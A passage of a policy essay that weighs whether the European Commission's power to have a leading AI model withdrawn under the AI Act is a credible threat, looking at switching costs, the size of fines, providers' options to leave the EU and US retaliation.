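These studies probably underestimate the effect of withdrawing a leading model today. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and few companies had built products that depended on it. Italians could also still use Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. Withdrawing OpenAI's models, rather than blocking one AI system as Italy did, would have stopped Copilot too.

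The loss would depend on how easily people could switch to another model. A programmer who could use a similar model from another company might lose a few hours, while a company that had tested its medical software only on the withdrawn model might lose months.

Some users may resist even when they have a replacement. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained.

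### Would a provider outside the EU believe the threat?

A provider that receives a withdrawal request can comply, refuse and risk a fine, or leave the EU altogether. Suppose an American company has €10 billion in annual turnover, including €1 billion from European sales of the model the Commission wants withdrawn. The maximum fine for refusing is €300 million, or about 110 days of the model's European revenue. If 30% of that revenue is profit, the fine equals a year's profit from the model in Europe.

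On these figures, the company would make more money by refusing to comply if the Commission needed more than a year to impose a second fine. But it could also lose customers, because banks and governments may not want a supplier that openly defies the Commission. The company may also need the Commission's goodwill for its other products.

Leaving the EU would be expensive for providers, and their threats to leave are not always credible. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Keeping a single model out of the EU is easier. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) there, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable.

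Europe's dependence on foreign models weakens the Commission's position. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, so a withdrawal could leave European businesses with worse tools than their competitors elsewhere. The Commission could more easily withdraw a model if several companies offer similar ones than if no other model can do the same job.

#### Pressure from the United States

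The US government has repeatedly threatened to retaliate over European digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum proposing tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that target American technology companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the country.

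The Commission fined Google and X despite earlier American threats, so American pressure does not always prevent enforcement. But both companies could pay and continue to operate in Europe. Withdrawing a leading American model would affect far more businesses on both sides of the Atlantic and probably provoke a stronger reaction. The Commission might also hesitate because the United States could retaliate in unrelated areas, such as trade in cars.

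#### Leverage or an empty threat?

The power may be useful mainly because it encourages providers to make promises. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use formal powers, including withdrawal requests, if dialogue is not enough. A provider might agree to add safeguards because even a small chance of losing the European market would worry its customers and investors. TikTok suspended its rewards scheme before the Commission had issued an order, which shows that such pressure can work, at least for a minor feature.

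The argument against this view is that threatening to withdraw a model gives the Commission little leverage if nobody expects it to follow through. A provider whose model is used by thousands of European companies knows that withdrawal would hurt those companies too, so it could offer weak commitments and expect the Commission to accept them.

Both arguments are partly right, because the threat's credibility depends on how much the Commission asks for. A provider could easily believe that the Commission would stop it from taking new customers for a month or make it bring back last month's version. These restrictions would cause European users little disruption, so the Commission could carry out the threat.

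Full withdrawal is a more credible threat in the first weeks after a model's release, when few businesses depend on it and most still have access to their previous model. This gives providers a reason to get a new model into as many products as possible before the Commission finishes examining it.
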